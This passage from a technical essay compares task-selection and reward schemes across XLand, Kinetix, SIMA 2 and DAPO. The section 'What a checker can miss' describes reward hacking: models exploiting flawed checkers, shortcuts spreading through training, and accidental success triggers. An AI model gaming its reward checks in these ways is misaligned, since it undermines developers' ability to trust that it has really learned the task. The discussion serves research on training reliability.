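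Choosing levels this way takes a lot of extra play. For the single robot, each round used 10 million steps to choose levels and only about 6.6 million to practise them. The extra play added little time because the simulator could run thousands of levels at once and the network didn't need updating. A run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for random sampling. The same method would add much more time in a slower world like XLand.

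With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success rates, but they differed on each agent's worst levels. To find these, the researchers tested every agent on 10,000 solvable random levels, picked out the ones where it did worst, and retested it on those so that bad luck in the first test wouldn't count against it. Agents trained by learnability did better over a wide range of cut-offs for which levels counted as worst.

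With four robots, the established curricula did no better than random sampling, and selecting tasks by learnability beat both. Selection by learnability also did best in XLand-MiniGrid, using the same computing time as prioritised replay. Throughout training there, it chose tasks with fewer rules than average, so the most useful tasks for this agent were simpler than typical ones.

AdA's designers had found that prioritised replay clearly helped. That doesn't contradict the other result, because they used a different score and a much stronger agent. But replay evidently doesn't reliably help in every world, and its success depends on how well the score identifies useful tasks.

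Ranking levels by regret worked well when the researchers could measure it. In the single-robot world, they ranked levels they knew to be solvable by the agent's failure rate, 1 − p, and this worked about as well as ranking by learnability. When they didn't know which levels were solvable, ranking by failure rate did badly because it selected impossible ones. Ranking by learnability excludes impossible levels, but also any solvable level where the agent has never succeeded. Like XLand's filter, it would skip a chasm world in which the agent always fell in.

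The researchers also tried giving equal weight to every level that the agent solved sometimes but not always. This did worse than weighting levels by p × (1 − p), but still beat the established curricula in both the single-robot world and XLand-MiniGrid. A much simpler selection rule can therefore still be useful, provided it removes the levels that the agent always or never solves.

The robot experiments provide less evidence about whether simple rewards are enough. The robot received 4 points for reaching its target and lost 4 for a collision, but it also got small rewards for moving closer and small penalties for passing near obstacles and for taking time. Rutherford and colleagues added the small rewards and penalties because the task was difficult.

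### Kinetix: one reward for many physics tasks

The same research group tried selection by learnability on a much wider range of tasks in *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024). They generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. In every puzzle, a green shape has to touch a blue one without touching a red one. The same goal can require an agent to drive a car, walk on jointed legs or fire a ball around obstacles.

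The main reward is about as simple as XLand's. The agent gets 1 point if green touches blue and loses 1 point if green touches red, and either event ends the episode. Unlike in XLand, the agent doesn't have to keep the goal satisfied. It also sees the position and speed of everything in the scene, so it needs no memory.

But the agent had help that neither XLand agent received, an ordinary shaping reward for getting closer:

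extra reward = κ × (dₜ − dₜ₊₁)

where dₜ is the distance between the green and blue shapes at timestep t, and κ is a number the researchers adjusted to keep this reward small. It is close to the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged. With the discount of 0.995 used in Kinetix, that form would be κ × (dₜ − 0.995 × dₜ₊₁). Leaving out the 0.995 amounts to adding a small penalty at every step, proportional to the remaining distance. Matthews and colleagues didn't test an agent without the shaping reward, so Kinetix can't show that the main reward would have been enough.

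The experiments did test how training tasks were chosen. Agents trained for 5 billion steps on generated puzzles, then faced hand-made puzzles they had never seen. Choosing training puzzles by learnability worked better than random sampling on small, medium and large puzzles. On the large ones, an agent trained with random sampling did worse than one that acted at random. Prioritised replay and ACCEL did not significantly improve on random sampling.

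Puzzle selection also mattered more than the network on medium puzzles. Matthews and colleagues replaced their network, which processes each object separately, with a simpler one that takes the whole scene as a single list of numbers. Performance fell sharply, but the simpler network trained on selected puzzles still did better than the original network trained on random ones. This resembles the 2021 ablation, where removing the task filter reduced performance more than replacing the network did.

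In Kinetix, however, random sampling was at an unusual disadvantage because most generated puzzles were either trivial or impossible. The generator discarded puzzles that could be solved by doing nothing, but it couldn't identify the impossible ones. A filter helps an agent more when the generator produces fewer useful tasks, so the size of the benefit in Kinetix doesn't predict the size in XLand.

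In a puzzle called Car-Ramp, a shaping reward can mislead an agent. A car has to jump a gap to reach a target, but it must first reverse away from the target to get a run-up, which loses it some of the shaping reward. Agents trained only on this puzzle never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent, which had never seen the puzzle, solved it about 5% of the time, and solved it reliably after a little extra training.

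The general agent had probably learned skills elsewhere that occasionally produced a successful jump, so the main reward had something to reinforce. XLand's fine-tuning results followed the same pattern. But Matthews and colleagues stress that their result was an exception, which they saw on only two of the 74 hand-made puzzles.

### Worlds where the simulator can't judge success

XLand and Kinetix can calculate their rewards because the program records where every object is. Most commercial video games don't make this information available, and a real room has no such record. In both cases, someone has to find another way to set tasks and judge the results.

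*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that follows instructions in many 3D games. It sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, which can also interpret images. The team first trained it to imitate recorded human play, together with examples of dialogue and reasoning that another Gemini model had written. It learned from rewards only after this training. The paper cites Silver and Sutton's case for learning from experience, but most of the gameplay data in the first stage came from humans.

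For the reward stage, people explored the games and suggested tasks that a player could complete from a given point. The team removed any task that a human couldn't finish within the time limit. This resembles a task filter, but one based on human ability rather than the agent's current ability. The agent got a reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about its surroundings. Some tasks also had shaping rewards to make the agent follow instructions better.

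Success is judged in three ways in the team's tests:

- Research worlds: a program checks the simulator's record, as in XLand.
- Commercial games: a program looks for particular text or colours on the screen, or checks the agent's key presses and mouse movements.
- Tasks that no program can easily check: five people each watch a video and decide whether the agent succeeded.

General pretraining was not enough for Gemini to play games competently. Without training on game data, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 is based on completed 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after the team had worked on the models' prompts. It remains unclear whether so few successes would have been enough for an agent to learn from reward, because the team reports no agent trained without human demonstrations.

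The team then tried to do without human judges and game data in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played. One Gemini model can propose tasks that look achievable from the agent's current situation, and another watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The scoring model is instructed to reward completing the task and penalise unnecessary actions, and the team adjusted these instructions to match human preferences on a small set of videos. The task-setting model can also identify the agent's weak skills and propose more practice, so its role is similar to that of XLand's filter.

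SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of experienced human players.

These scores came from the same type of judge that had guided the training, so some of the gain could reflect the judge's biases. Progress in the game is a better check. With people giving it instructions, the improved agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

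The last experiment also replaced the conventional game with worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, which creates interactive worlds from a text description or image. The worlds have no list of objects for a program to check, so Gemini again judged success from video. Training in generated city scenes improved the agent's scores on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural scenes. The tasks were mainly about finding and reaching things, so the results are weak evidence about longer or more complicated goals.

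*SIMA 2* therefore doesn't support the idea that a simple reward needs less help in a richer world. Its reward may be simple in form, but producing it can require a model that interprets instructions and video, and the agent was first trained on extensive human data.

### Pass-or-fail rewards for language models

Mathematics questions are easier to judge, because a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one. Researchers can therefore train a language model with a reward almost as simple as XLand's. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes an open system that trains a model this way, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

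DAPO builds on a method called group relative policy optimisation. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the program compares each answer's reward with the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With 16 answers per question, as in DAPO, the advantages are:

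| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | None to score |

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, or all 16 are right, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the question has no effect on the model. An untrained XLand agent has the same problem when every attempt earns 0, but here it also affects questions the model has mastered.

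The method already favours questions of medium difficulty. If p is the share of correct answers, the absolute values of the 16 advantages add up to 32 × √(p × (1 − p)), which is largest when half the answers are correct. This sum is proportional to the square root of Rutherford and colleagues' learnability measure.

#### What the difficulty filter adds

As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly every time, and fewer questions in each batch contribute to learning. DAPO therefore discards every question with 0 or 16 correct answers and keeps drawing new ones until it has a full batch of 512. Its developers call this dynamic sampling. They added it last, after four other changes, and measured each version on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students:

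| Version | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Basic group-relative method | 30 |
| Also ignoring answers cut off for length | 36 |
| Also giving unlikely words more room to become likely | 38 |
| Also penalising very long answers gradually | 41 |
| Also giving every word fragment equal weight | 42 |
| Also filtering questions by difficulty | 50 |

The filter brought the largest single gain, 8 points. But each row builds on the one before, so the filter might have added more or less if it had come first. The model scored 42 without it, so the filter was not essential. XLand agents with a teacher could likewise learn something from unfiltered tasks.

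DAPO's filter changes training less than XLand's does, because a question it rejects would have contributed nothing anyway, apart from any effect of the length penalty, while a task that XLand's filter rejects could still have taught the agent something. The main benefit of DAPO's filter is that each update draws on 512 useful questions instead of, say, 256, but the model has to write extra answers. DAPO needs no separate trial episodes, because the answers it uses to test a question are also used for training if the question passes.

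DAPO's filter is also looser than XLand's illustrative settings, which would reject a task where the agent succeeds three times in ten. DAPO would almost always keep a question with that success rate. It keeps a question with probability 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶, where p is now the model's true success rate. This is over 99% when p is 30%, but only about 15% when p is 1%.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for this reason. It argues that using the same number of answers for every question confines training to a narrow band of difficulty and may stop a model from improving at the edge of its ability. It proposes varying the number of answers. With 64 answers instead of 16, a question with a 1% success rate would produce at least one success about 47% of the time. The weakness comes from comparing small groups, not from the filter, since the hard questions would have no effect without the filter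 either.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but gives extra weight to the rare correct answers on hard questions. Neither approach can help with a question the model never answers correctly.

Filtering doesn't always improve accuracy. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, with groups of eight answers, dynamic sampling raised the quantity that training maximises but not the model's accuracy, and used considerably more computation. It suggests that the filter may remove a question's correct answers and leave only inferior ones. But DAPO's filter keeps or discards all the answers to a question together, so the version in these experiments may have worked differently. The result is still a reason not to expect an 8-point gain everywhere.

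#### Where the first successes came from

DAPO started from Qwen2.5-32B, a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. The model scored close to 0% on the competition at first, but it must have answered some training questions correctly, or the filter could not have filled a batch. An untrained network producing random words would almost never solve one.

Pretraining therefore made success common enough for the reward to reinforce it, as self reward-play and teachers did for the 2021 XLand agents. It also gave the model habits and assumptions from human writing that the pass-or-fail reward doesn't specify. By the test for implicit specification, pretraining matters at least as much as any of XLand's additions, because it influences which of many equally successful ways of answering the model adopts.

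The length penalty is a more direct example. It is 0 for answers of up to 16,384 tokens, or word fragments, then falls steadily to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty changes the best behaviour under the reward from answering correctly at any length to answering correctly within 16,384 tokens.

### What a checker can miss

A simple reward depends on the program or model that decides when to give it. DAPO's developers used a fixed rule because models trained to judge answers are vulnerable to reward hacking, where the model being trained earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. But mathematical answers come in many formats, and a program that applies a fixed rule may fail to recognise a correct one. To avoid this, the developers had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer is a whole number. For example,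 if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c.

This makes checking more reliable but loses information. If the correct answer is (3 + √5)/2, the program checks for 10. A model that wrongly arrives at (2 + √5)/3 also gets 10 and receives the full reward. Such coincidences may be rare, but the program can't distinguish them from real successes, and it never examines the reasoning.

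A difficulty filter can remove some faulty questions by accident. If the answer key is wrong, a model that always solves the problem correctly will always fail, and the filter will discard the question. But if a shortcut sometimes fools the checker, the results will be mixed and the question will stay. Training will then make the shortcut more common. The filter measures only how often answers pass, so it can't distinguish a usefully hard question from one with a flaw that the model has begun to exploit.

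The SIMA Team had to tighten its checks because the earlier tests counted a task as complete as soon as certain text appeared on the screen, which an agent could trigger by accident. For many tasks, the text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, and in some the agent may take only a few further actions after succeeding. The previous agent, SIMA 1, scores lower on the new tests, which suggests that some of its earlier successes were accidental, although the team also added harder tasks.

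XLand's simulator largely avoids such false readings. But as the Stop Rolling task showed, even an accurate checker can't enforce a requirement the designers left out of the goal.

### How far the comparison goes

The systems differ most in how a beginner came to earn its first rewards:

| System | Main reward | Extra rewards | Likely source of the first successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 XLand agent | 1 for each timestep of success | Self reward-play, for two generations | Self reward-play and the task filter |
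| AdA | 1 for each timestep of success | None | Task selection and simpler goals |
| Kinetix | 1 for success, −1 for failure | Getting closer to the target | The distance reward and task selection |
| SIMA 2 | Success at a task or question | Shaping on some tasks | Pretraining and human demonstrations |
| DAPO | 1 for a correct answer, −1 otherwise | Penalty for long answers | Pretraining on text |

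Only the 2021 XLand team tested removing the help that a beginner agent relied on most. The later experiments mostly compare ways of choosing tasks for agents that kept their other help. They are good evidence that task selection often matters, but they can't show whether it matters more than pretraining, demonstrations or a distance reward.

The systems' scores aren't comparable because a solved puzzle in Kinetix, a correct answer in DAPO and a normalised score in XLand measure different things. One step of a robot simulation also isn't equivalent to one word of an answer. The later systems don't repeat XLand's competitive games, where an agent's success rate depends on its opponent as well as its own skill.

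The newer selection methods would also need changes to work in XLand. Learnability and DAPO's filter are both designed for attempts that either pass or fail, while an XLand agent can score anything from 0 to 900. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of an agent's scores on the same level. This would favour a task like the narrow ridge, which the agent only sometimes crosses. But like AdA's fitness score, it would also overrate tasks that depend on luck.
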